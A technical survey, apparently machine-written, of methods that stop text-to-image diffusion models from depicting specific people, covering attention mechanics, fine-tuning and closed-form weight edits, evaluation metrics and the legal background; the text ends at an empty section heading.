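# Preventing Generative Models from Depicting Specific People by Editing Attention and Activations

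## How an image generator turns a name into a face

Concept erasure is the practice of changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen person, object or style but still produces everything else. It is in demand because developers train text-to-image systems on enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web. Many of those captions name people, so the system can draw a recognisable portrait of an actor or a politician from the name alone. Researchers call the person to be suppressed the target. Suppression methods differ mainly in which of the few stages between name and face they change.

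Nearly all the published evidence concerns diffusion models, and much of it comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that anyone can download. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but researchers still often use it for tests because they can inspect it, modify it with little compute and compare their results with earlier work.

### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to real pictures, from a little to enough to hide the picture completely, and adjust a neural network until it predicts that noise well. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise present, the software subtracts part of that estimate, and these two steps repeat until a clean picture is left.

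Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this much cheaper with the design behind Stable Diffusion. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that expands the grid into a picture again. All the adding and removing of noise then happens on the small grid. The training objective is

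$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise in it, $y$ is the prompt, $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Training makes the squared gap between true and predicted noise as small as possible, on average over pictures, prompts and noise levels. There is no folder of portraits inside the finished model that a developer could delete. Whatever allows it to draw a particular actor lies in the same parameters that draw everybody else.

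The later steps matter more for identity than the early ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this in *MACE*, a method for erasing up to 100 people at once, using the example of a user who asks for Paul Walker or Paul Wesley. The early steps form a vague outline that could belong to anyone, and the details of one man's face fill in only after a turning point. An edit confined to the later steps therefore has a better chance of affecting only the intended person than one that disturbs the early steps, which risks spoiling images of every Paul.

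### How the words reach the picture

The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, called its embedding. An embedding also carries information about other words in the prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. A method that neutralises only the tokens of a name may therefore leave enough information in the surrounding tokens' embeddings for the model to draw the person's face.

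The embeddings enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers, which in Stable Diffusion work at four resolutions of the grid, from 64 by 64 down to 8 by 8, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). Rombach and colleagues define the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t)$, $K = W_K\,\tau_\theta(y)$ and $V = W_V\,\tau_\theta(y)$. Each patch of the picture-in-progress, represented by $\varphi(z_t)$, supplies a query. Each token supplies two vectors, a key and a value. The product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their length $d$, is a score for how relevant that token is to that patch. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for one patch are positive and add up to 1. The layer then adds up the values in proportion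 to those weights and passes the result on.

For example, suppose a patch attends to two words with scores of 2 and 0. The first weight is $e^2/(e^2+e^0) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88$, which leaves 0.12 for the second. If the first word's value is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1), the output is 0.88 × (1, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 1) = (0.88, 0.12), so the first word contributes most of the patch's output.

Changing the first word's key so that its score drops to −2 swaps the weights to 0.12 and 0.88, and the output becomes (0.12, 0.88). The word's value is the same as before, but it now contributes little to the output. If the key keeps its original setting and the value changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), the weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12 and the output becomes (0.44, 0.56). The word has as much influence as before but contributes something different. When the first word is a celebrity's name, editing its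 key changes where the name has influence, and editing its value changes what the name contributes there, for instance to the features of an unspecified person. The replacement is called the anchor. Lu and colleagues used "a woman" as the anchor for Melania Trump and "a person" for their larger groups.

A real model computes every word's key with the same matrix, $W_K$, and every word's value with another, $W_V$, so nobody can adjust one word's key by hand. If an edit adds a matrix $\Delta W$ to $W_K$, the key of any other word with embedding $e$ shifts by $\Delta W e$, which is zero only if $e$ is orthogonal to every row of $\Delta W$. Bill Murray shares a first name with Bill Clinton, so an edit aimed at Clinton can affect Murray too. Murray is in this sense a neighbour, someone who resembles the target but whom the edit should leave alone, and harm to him counts as collateral damage.

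Lu and colleagues also tested editing only one of the two matrices. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how often an automatic detector still recognised the erased people and 100 others they wanted to keep.

| What they trained | Training steps | Erased people still recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 50 | 12.72% | 80.54% |
| Values only | 5 | 12.72% | 80.45% |
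| Values only | 50 | 0.77% | 38.65% |
| Keys and values | 50 | 4.31% | 84.56% |

Five training steps on the values had about as much effect as fifty on the keys. Fifty steps on the values left the model almost unable to depict the targeted people, but also removed most of the people it was meant to keep. Training both together gave the best balance between removing the targets and preserving everyone else. These results come from one method on one model, and a different training objective might change the comparison.

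In *Empty Space*, Novello and Tonello (2026) report that methods which rewrite the key and value matrices with a formula are typically much weaker on Stable Diffusion XL, which has 340 million key and value parameters, than on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 19 million. The drop is clearest for artistic styles and nudity, and they suspect that the larger model spreads the information about a concept more thinly. Many newer generators also replace the separate cross-attention layer with joint attention, in which text and picture pass through the same layers. A good result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a current generator.

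### Guidance amplifies the difference a name makes

A diffusion model that simply follows its training tends to match the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the prompt at random in some proportion of cases, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the network then makes both predictions, and the software combines them:

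$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $c$ is the encoded prompt and $w$ is the guidance strength. The formula is equivalent to $\epsilon_\theta(z_t) + (1+w)\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$, so it multiplies the difference the prompt makes by $1+w$. Many later authors call $1+w$ the guidance scale, so that a scale of 1 means no extra guidance. For example, if the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the grid without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided prediction at $w = 6$ is 7 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.2 = 0.9.

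Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but reduces their variety. Researchers are still discussing why guidance works so well. Ho and Salimans derived it by analogy with a classifier that pushes the picture towards the requested label, but the combined prediction does not in general correspond to any such classifier. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) credits Karras and colleagues with the explanation that a weaker version of a model makes the same errors as the stronger one, only larger, so moving away from the weaker version cancels them.

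If an edit makes the prediction for a name identical to the prediction for a blank prompt, it leaves no difference for guidance to amplify. If the edit leaves a fifth of the difference, 0.02 in the example above, guidance still multiplies it by seven and gives 0.34, compared with 0.2 under complete suppression. A likeness that seems to be gone at a low guidance strength might therefore show again at a higher one, so a careful test would vary the setting.

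### Why people want a likeness suppressed

Some of the pressure comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased, often called the right to be forgotten. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, describe it as a key catalyst for research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget individual data points, such as one photograph. They distinguish this from concept erasure, which they call concept unlearning and which targets a whole category of output, such as every picture of one person. The distinction matters for someone with thousands of photographs online, because a model that forgot any one of them would draw the face just as well.

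How Article 17 applies to a trained model is less settled than its wording suggests. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. According to *AI development meets GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the board holds that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each model individually. *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, by the company Enzai, explains that a model counts as anonymous if it is unlikely that anyone could identify the people in the training data or extract their data through queries. Velli (2024) adds that, in the board's view, people can make Article 17 requests if a developer processed their data unlawfully. The opinion does not bind companies, though regulators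 will probably follow it. A developer who hoped to meet an erasure request by suppressing a face would still have to show that users could not retrieve the face with some other query.

Likeness rights are a separate matter because they protect a person's face or voice whether or not anyone mishandled data. The law on them is still changing. *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would create a federal right in one's voice and likeness. The bill would require online platforms to take down AI-generated images that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (Roll Call, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill on the Senate floor that would let people sue over AI deepfakes,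 in a dispute with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

Denmark's government moved in the same direction a week later with a bill that would ban sharing lifelike digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. The bill still needed parliament's approval when The News International published *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) on 8 October. It follows a political agreement of June 2025 and allows satire and parody, except for misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The proposed Danish ban and the American takedown duty both apply to pictures that people share, and a developer could respond by editing the model or by adding a filter.

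### Why filters and cleaner data fall short

A prompt filter blocks requests that contain a listed name. An output filter withholds a finished picture if a recogniser finds a listed face in it. Both can work well for a company that runs the generator on its own servers, but once the company publishes the model, anyone who downloads it can delete the filter. This is the main reason that both Lu and colleagues and Novello and Tonello give for changing the model itself.

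Removing a person's pictures from the training data is more thorough, and may be the cleanest solution for future models. An existing model would have to be retrained from scratch, which Lu and colleagues estimate would take more than 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors for Stable Diffusion. Filtering the data also doesn't always work well. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 trained it on data curated to exclude explicit pictures, but when Lu and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts through it, a nudity detector still found 586 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for version 1.4. A single person may be easier to remove than nudity, or harder if they appear unnamed in the background of other people's photographs.

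People can also protect their photographs by cloaking them, which means making faint changes to a photograph before posting it so that a model learns little from it. Cloaking does not protect photographs that are already online.

Interventions inside the model either edit its weights or steer its activations. A weight edit permanently changes the parameters, through further training or a formula, so anyone who copies the model also copies the edit. Activation steering leaves the parameters unchanged and alters the model's internal vectors while it generates. Steering is easier to switch on for one person and off for another, but users of a published model can leave out the steering code, just as they can leave out a filter.

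### How researchers measure the result

The most common measure for real people is the accuracy of a celebrity detector, usually the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source classifier that assigns a famous name to a face. Lu and colleagues built the standard test around it. They picked 200 celebrities whose portraits by Stable Diffusion 1.4 the detector recognises more than 99% of the time, and divided them into 100 to erase and 100 to retain. They then generated 25 pictures of each from five prompts, among them "a sketch of" the person and the person at a public event. A good method gives low accuracy on the erased group and high accuracy on the retained one. To express both in one figure they take the harmonic mean

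$$H_c = \frac{2}{(1-\text{Acc}_e)^{-1} + (\text{Acc}_s)^{-1}}$$

where $\text{Acc}_e$ is the accuracy on erased people and $\text{Acc}_s$ on retained people. The harmonic mean punishes a failure on either side. Training the values alone for 50 steps scores only 55.63% on it despite almost perfect erasure, while training keys and values together scores 89.78%. Even the untouched model does not reach 100% on these prompts. The detector names 96.48% of the pictures from the first group correctly and 93.88% of those from the second, and those are the proper baselines.

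A low detector score can be misleading, because a picture without any face also counts as a success. Lu and colleagues found that models edited with ESD, an early fine-tuning method, often produced pictures with no person in them when asked for an erased celebrity. That may be acceptable to the celebrity, but it is a poor result for a developer who wanted an ordinary stranger to appear instead, so they also report the share of pictures that contain a face. The detector can only name people it was trained on, which makes it of little use to a private individual. It also scores only its top guess, and human viewers may still recognise the target in a portrait where the target comes a close second. The retained group is a list of other celebrities, not lookalikes, and an average over 100 of them can hide serious damage to the two or three closest to the target.

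Face-recognition similarity can be measured for anyone with a reference photograph, not just people on the detector's fixed list of names. A network such as ArcFace turns a cropped face into a vector, and researchers compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of a generated face and a real photograph. A score near 1 indicates the same person, and a score near 0 indicates no more resemblance than between strangers. The score therefore shows degrees of resemblance, while the detector gives only a hit or a miss. It can't be computed for an image without a face, so the results depend on whether researchers exclude such images or count them as zero. Blur, a turned head or a painterly style can also lower the score without making the person harder for a human to recognise.

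CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a text by comparing the vectors that CLIP's image and text networks produce for them. A lower score on prompts that name the target suggests erasure, while a higher score on ordinary captions suggests that the model still follows instructions. The score is a crude test of identity, because a portrait of a stranger can still include the man, suit and formal setting implied by a prompt like "Bill Clinton in an official photo".

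The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two whole collections of pictures. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a vector of features, and the distance is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and the covariance of the features in each collection. Lower is better. Lu and colleagues computed it from 30,000 captions in MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. It catches general breakdown very well. When they erased 100 artistic styles with an earlier method, Unified Concept Editing, FID rose from the original model's 14.04 to 77.72. Small movements mean much less. Their own method brought it down to 12.71 on the same task, which hardly proves that erasing painters improves a model, and they observe themselves that fine-tuning moves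 FID and CLIP score in no consistent direction. Captions of everyday scenes also rarely name anyone, so a model could lose Bill Murray entirely with no visible effect on its FID.

### Suppression and removal

All of these measures are based on the pictures a model produces from some list of prompts. They can establish suppression, meaning the target no longer appears under ordinary prompts. Removal is a far stronger condition, in which the model can no longer produce the target by any route, as if it had never learned the face.

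Researchers often conflate removal with suppression. Lu and colleagues define their goal as a model "incapable of generating images depicting the concepts", which is removal, but they test it on celebrities with five prompt templates, which can show only suppression. The mechanism gives some reason to expect suppression without removal. An edit to the keys and values changes what a name contributes to the picture, while the convolutions and self-attention layers that generate the face may stay the same. A user might then recover the face through an unusual description, a starting photograph or an embedding found by computer search. The face may also return without anyone trying to recover it, since Suriyakumar and colleagues found that later training on pictures of other celebrities can restore an erased one.

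## Fine-tuning a model to stop responding to a name

Fine-tuning means briefly training a finished model further, usually with a new objective. Two groups showed in March 2023 that fine-tuning could erase a concept, and researchers in 2026 still compare new methods with theirs. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained Stable Diffusion to reduce its attention to a name. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) trained it to move away from whatever the name would normally add to a picture.

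### Turning attention away from the name

Simpler fixes can damage the model's images of other people. Zhang and colleagues note that deleting the tokens of "Hillary Clinton" from the model's vocabulary could also spoil prompts for Bill Clinton. Training the model to produce unrelated pictures for a name causes similar problems. In an earlier version of *Forget-Me-Not*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned "Johnny Depp" on pictures of an unspecified man, and details of those pictures then appeared in portraits of Bill Gates and Taylor Swift.

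Forget-Me-Not needs a few pictures of the target, real or generated. At each training step the software adds a random amount of noise to one of them and runs it through the network with a prompt that contains the name. It ignores how well the network predicts the noise. Instead it collects the attention weights that the patches of the picture give to the name's tokens, in every cross-attention layer, and computes the loss

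$$L = \sum_{a \in A} \lVert a^{[n]} \rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the set of attention maps and $a^{[n]}$ is the part of a map that belongs to the name's tokens. Training then adjusts the parameters to make $L$ smaller. A patch that gives a name 0.88 of its attention adds 0.88² = 0.77 to the loss, while a patch that gives it 0.12 adds only 0.014.

Attention weights must add up to 1, so any attention taken from the name goes to the other tokens in the prompt. The loss has no anchor, so it doesn't specify what should appear instead. The results in the published examples were usually sensible. Zhang reports that "Elon Musk" still produced a man and "Taylor Swift" a woman, with pose and clothing mostly unchanged.

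Erasing Musk took about 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also erased Musk and Swift together, and saw small changes in pose and style in pictures of Bill Gates and of "man". They suspect that erasing a concept affects closely related concepts more than distant ones. After they erased Daniel Craig in another test, the prompt "James Bond" began to produce pictures of other actors who had played the part.

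Most of this evidence is sample pictures. The one measurement, the memorization score, uses textual inversion to search for the embedding that best reproduces a set of photographs. The score is the similarity between that embedding and the embedding of the name. For Musk, it fell from 0.943 to 0.848. In the earlier version it fell from 0.863 to 0.585, nearly three times as far, so the result seems to depend heavily on experimental details. Neither pair of scores measures how often a viewer would still recognise Musk.

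When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole denoising network instead of only its cross-attention layers, the network sometimes broke down before it stopped producing the target. They also warn that some concepts need their own manually chosen settings.

### Training against the concept's own direction

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no pictures at all, only a name or short description. It uses a frozen copy of the original model, with parameters $\theta^*$, and a copy to train, with parameters $\theta$. At each step the trainable copy partly generates a picture from the name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without, and the software combines the two predictions into a target for the trainable copy:

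$$\epsilon_{target} = \epsilon_0 - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0)$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the frozen copy's prediction with the name $c$, $\epsilon_0$ is its prediction without the name, and $\eta$ sets the erasure strength. The bracket contains the difference that the name makes to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this difference to strengthen a likeness, while ESD subtracts one.

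In the earlier example, the original model predicts 0.2 without the name and 0.3 with it, so at $\eta = 1$ the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2 after training, guidance at $w = 6$ gives 7 × 0.1 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.5, compared with 0.9 in the original model. Guidance then moves the picture away from the likeness.

Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a goal about probabilities:

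$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The edited model should be less likely to produce a picture $x$ the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid c)/P(x)$. The gradient of the edited model's log-probability is therefore the original model's gradient without the concept, minus $\eta$ times the difference between its gradients with and without the concept. Replacing these gradients with the diffusion model's noise predictions gives the training target above.

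ESD teaches the model to avoid drawing a person when prompted with their name, but not to draw someone else instead. This may be why Lu and colleagues so often got pictures without any person from ESD models.

The effect also depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. ESD-u trains the other layers of the denoising network, which contribute to a thing's appearance whether or not the prompt mentions it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles also lost some of their features, while ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named Van Gogh. They recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for things like nudity, which can appear unrequested. Either could be suitable for erasing a person's face. ESD-x should affect depictions of other people less, but it leaves more of the weights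 that produce the face unchanged.

Their paper contains no tests on people's faces. The closest evidence is a test of ESD-u on ten kinds of object. On average, a classifier's recognition rate fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but reduced recognition of the other objects to 49.4%. After "church" was erased, the classifier still recognised churches 54.2% of the time, because the model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the buildings.

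A larger $\eta$ removes more of the target concept but does more damage to other concepts. In a test on nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered the recognition of ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta = 10$ removed 92% and lowered recognition by 34%.

### Redirecting the picture as well as the words

ESD-x and Forget-Me-Not both train the model to change how it responds to a name. *VISUALERASE* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can stop responding to the name and still be able to draw the face. Its method trains the model on pairs of pictures, so that the model also learns to turn an unfinished picture of the target into a picture of someone else.

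For Taylor Swift they used 50 source pictures. Software found Swift's face in each, and an image generator replaced it with an invented one, guided by the edges and depth of the original so that pose, expression and lighting stayed similar. Every pixel outside the face region remained the same. The training target follows from how noise enters a picture. If $z^{src}$ is the latent of the source picture, its noisy version is $z_t^{src} = \alpha_t z^{src} + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of picture and noise. The noise prediction that would lead from there to the altered picture $z^{ref}$ is

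$$\epsilon_t^{redir} = \frac{z_t^{src} - \alpha_t z^{ref}}{\sigma_t}$$

For example, if the source value is 1, the noise is 0.5, $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$, the noisy value is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Normal fine-tuning would train the model to predict the noise, 0.5. If the altered picture, which shows the invented face, has the value 0.4 at that point, the new target is (1.1 − 0.32)/0.6 = 1.3. Removing that much noise gives (1.1 − 0.78)/0.8 = 0.4, the value in the altered picture.

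The model is trained to match this target both with the picture's caption and with a blank prompt. Because the blank prompt contains no name, training on it acts directly on the image side. This is risky because guidance uses the blank-prompt prediction for every picture. A third loss term limits the damage by keeping the model's predictions on the altered pictures close to those of the original model. When Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, FID on everyday captions rose from 14.0 to 22.0 without this term, but only to 14.7 with it.

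They compared the result for Swift with those from ESD and STEREO, which repeatedly searches for embeddings that bring the target back and then trains against them.

| | Original model | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift recognised under ordinary prompts | 100% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| FID on everyday captions (lower is better) | 14.0 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| CLIP score on everyday captions (higher is better) | 26.6 | 26.5 | 24.6 | 26.7 |

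They also ran seven attacks, which are attempts to recover the target. The detector reported Swift in at most 8% of the VisualErase pictures under any attack, whereas several attacks recovered her from the ESD model almost every time. Six of the attacks search for a prompt or an embedding. The seventh uses no text and succeeded in 6% of cases.

These results are strong, but they cover only one singer. Xiang and colleagues report no measurements for other celebrities after erasing Swift, and tests with everyday captions would reveal little about damage to the model's depictions of people who look like her. The experiment also used the same celebrity detector to locate the faces, check the invented replacements and evaluate the final pictures, so a likeness that the detector misses could have gone unnoticed throughout.

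### Confining the change to a few directions

VisualErase protects other content by training on examples of what to keep. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) limits the directions in which the model's internal vectors may change. The method runs the original model on prompts that place the target in many contexts and records the vectors inside selected layers. It then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which those vectors vary most. For Ariana Grande, 6 to 12 directions per layer covered more than 99% of the variation, in layers with 640 or 1,280 dimensions. The authors acknowledge that this small number does not prove the directions are specific to Grande. Some may describe portraits of singers in general.

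GRACE leaves the original weights frozen and trains adapters, small networks that add a correction to a layer's output. The training needs to know what a picture should show once the target is gone. Gong and colleagues calculate this from the prompt itself. If $e_c$ is the CLIP vector of the prompt and $e_s$ that of the name, both of length 1, they compute

$$\tilde{e}_{safe} = e_c - (e_c^{\top} e_s)\,e_s$$

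and rescale the result to length 1. With a name at (1, 0) and a prompt at (0.6, 0.8), this leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling. That is the part of the prompt that has nothing to do with the name. One term of the loss rewards pictures whose CLIP vector is close to it. The other penalises the share of each correction that falls outside the target's directions.

During generation, a gate measures how much of the current internal vector lies along those directions and strengthens the adapter when the share is high. A prompt for a landscape should leave the adapters nearly inactive. The gate also makes GRACE easier to remove than ESD. Because the adapters' strength changes with every picture, a developer can't merge them into the original weights, and anyone who downloads the model could leave them out.

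Gong and colleagues erased up to 50 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| People erased | Erased people still recognised | Retained people recognised | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | 90.12% | 26.73 |
| 10 | 1.46% | 88.71% | 25.78 |
| 20 | 2.16% | 86.94% | 24.11 |
| 50 | 3.29% | 83.02% | 22.86 |

Erasure stays strong as more people are erased, but other celebrities become harder to recognise and the pictures fit their prompts less well. GRACE retained more people than its competitors in this test, including MACE, which scored 78.57% after 50 erasures. Yet Lu and colleagues reported 84.56% for MACE after 100 erasures, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and their own list of people, so differences of a few points between methods may come as much from the test as from the method. An attack that searched for embeddings to restore Ariana Grande succeeded against GRACE in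 36% of cases.

### Time, training prompts and other faces

Fine-tuning a model for one target takes minutes. Gong and colleagues report that ESD takes 0.7 hours per target and GRACE takes 0.11 hours plus 0.08 hours of preparation. VisualErase took 14.2 minutes for Van Gogh's style on an H100 data-centre processor, not counting the time to make the pairs. This is a trivial amount of time for a single complaint, but a thousand separate requests would take ESD about 700 hours, and the training would have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

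*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cuts training to seconds by changing only the text encoder, so that prompts with the target produce nearly the same embeddings as prompts without it. This suits a company that runs its own service, but it offers little protection for a published version of Stable Diffusion, because the original encoder is public and a user could put it back.

Erasure also depends on the prompts used in training. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, argue that a bare name describes a person poorly, because the model learned about that person from many settings and phrasings. When they added moderate noise to the embedding of "a photo of Church", a classifier still listed a church among its top five guesses for 91% of the pictures. Training on one fixed phrase may therefore fail to erase the concept for similar phrasings.

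Fine-tuning on a bare name can also erase too much. Pictures of Barack Obama often include a suit or an American flag, and an objective like ESD's doesn't distinguish these from his identity. Pham and colleagues therefore train on matched prompts, such as "Henry Cavill waving" paired with a neutral anchor who is also waving, so that only the identity differs.

Their clearest figures are for objects. When they erased five objects with ESD, the classifier recognised the objects they wanted to keep 47.0% of the time. Adding varied prompts without matched anchors improved erasure but lowered that figure to 35.0%, while pairing the prompts with matched anchors raised it to 73.0%. In their celebrity tests, matched prompts roughly halved an automatic score for how much of the target remained.

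Because faces share parameters, better prompts don't fully solve the problem of similar faces, and the damage can be hard to predict. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports FID separately for each retained celebrity. After an existing method called AdaVD erased Bruce Lee, Tom Cruise's pictures had an FID of 13.11, about twice that of Marilyn Monroe's or Anne Hathaway's. Cruise was the only other man on the list, which might explain the difference, but he also had the highest FID when the same method erased Monroe, at 9.33, above both women. A developer who checked only the people most like Monroe would have missed the damage to Cruise's pictures.

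The task is harder still when a picture includes two people. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested prompts that named both a target, such as Elon Musk or Anna Kendrick, and a person to keep. Most existing methods in the comparison either altered the whole image or failed to suppress the target.

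## Rewriting the key and value matrices with a formula

Fine-tuning adjusts a model through many small corrections, but new key and value matrices can be calculated directly with a formula because each matrix turns a word's embedding into a key or a value with a single multiplication. A developer can decide what output each name should give and then solve for the matrix that comes closest to producing those outputs, much like fitting a straight line to data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 32 of these matrices, two in each of its 16 cross-attention layers, according to *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026).

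*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents the formula that several later methods extend. The method, called UCE, needs no pictures or training, and an edit takes less than a minute.

### Solving for the new matrix

UCE starts from two lists. One contains the names to erase, each with an anchor to take its place, and the other contains names to preserve. If $c_i$ is the embedding of a name to erase, $c_i^*$ that of its anchor and $c_j$ that of a name to preserve, the new matrix $W$ should minimise

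$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{old} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{old} c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum is small when every erased name gives the output that its anchor gave before. The second is small when the preserved names still give their old outputs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{i \in E} (W c_i - W^{old} c_i^*)\,c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} (W c_j - W^{old} c_j)\,c_j^{T} = 0$$

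Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

$$W = W^{old}\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i^* c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The software applies this formula to each key matrix and each value matrix in turn.

The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together cover every dimension of the embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Short lists can't do that, so Gandikota and colleagues add one artificial embedding per dimension to the preserve list, with a 1 in that dimension and 0 everywhere else. This has the same effect as a general penalty on the size of the change to the matrix.

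An earlier method called TIME relied on that general penalty alone. It was designed to change a model's default assumptions, for instance by making the roses blue when the prompt is "a pack of roses". The penalty protects all directions equally, so an edit that makes doctors female may do the same to teachers. With UCE, the developer can protect teachers by adding them to the preserve list.

Most people's names span several tokens. UCE matches the last token of the name with the last token of the anchor, so an edit for Bill Clinton uses the embedding of "Clinton". That embedding carries information from the preceding "Bill", which helps distinguish him from Hillary Clinton, though perhaps not completely.

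### Why people who resemble the target suffer

A small example shows what the formula does to a neighbour. Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions and the original matrix is the identity, so every embedding comes out unchanged. The target is (1, 0), the anchor is (0, 1), and a neighbour who resembles the target is at (0.8, 0.6). The developer wants the target to give (0, 1) and wants the anchor and the neighbour to stay where they are. All three goals have equal weight. The formula gives

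$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 1.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.32 & 0.24 \\ 0.68 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

The target moves to (0.32, 0.68), about two thirds of the way to the anchor. The neighbour was on the preserve list but still moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 1.0), which halves its first coordinate. The anchor moves too, to (0.24, 0.76).

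No matrix could have met all three goals, so the formula can only spread the error among the three names. The neighbour's embedding equals 0.8 times the target's plus 0.6 times the anchor's, and multiplying by a matrix preserves such sums. If the matrix maps the target to (0, 1) and keeps the anchor at (0, 1), it must map the neighbour to 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0, 1.4).

The developer can influence how it does so by giving the neighbour more or less weight:

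| Weight on the neighbour | Target's output (goal: 0, 1) | Neighbour's output (goal: 0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |
| 1 | (0.32, 0.68) | (0.4, 1.0) |
| 9 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.72, 0.68) |

If the neighbour is not protected, the edit erases the target completely, but the neighbour loses everything it had in common with the target. With a protection weight of 9, the neighbour barely changes, but more than half of the target remains.

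A two-dimensional example exaggerates the conflict. With 768 dimensions, one name's embedding is rarely an exact mixture of a few others, so a matrix that satisfies a short list usually exists. But separating two similar names may require a large change to the original matrix, which also affects people on neither list. Longer lists are also harder to satisfy because their embeddings span more of the space.

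### How many names the formula can handle

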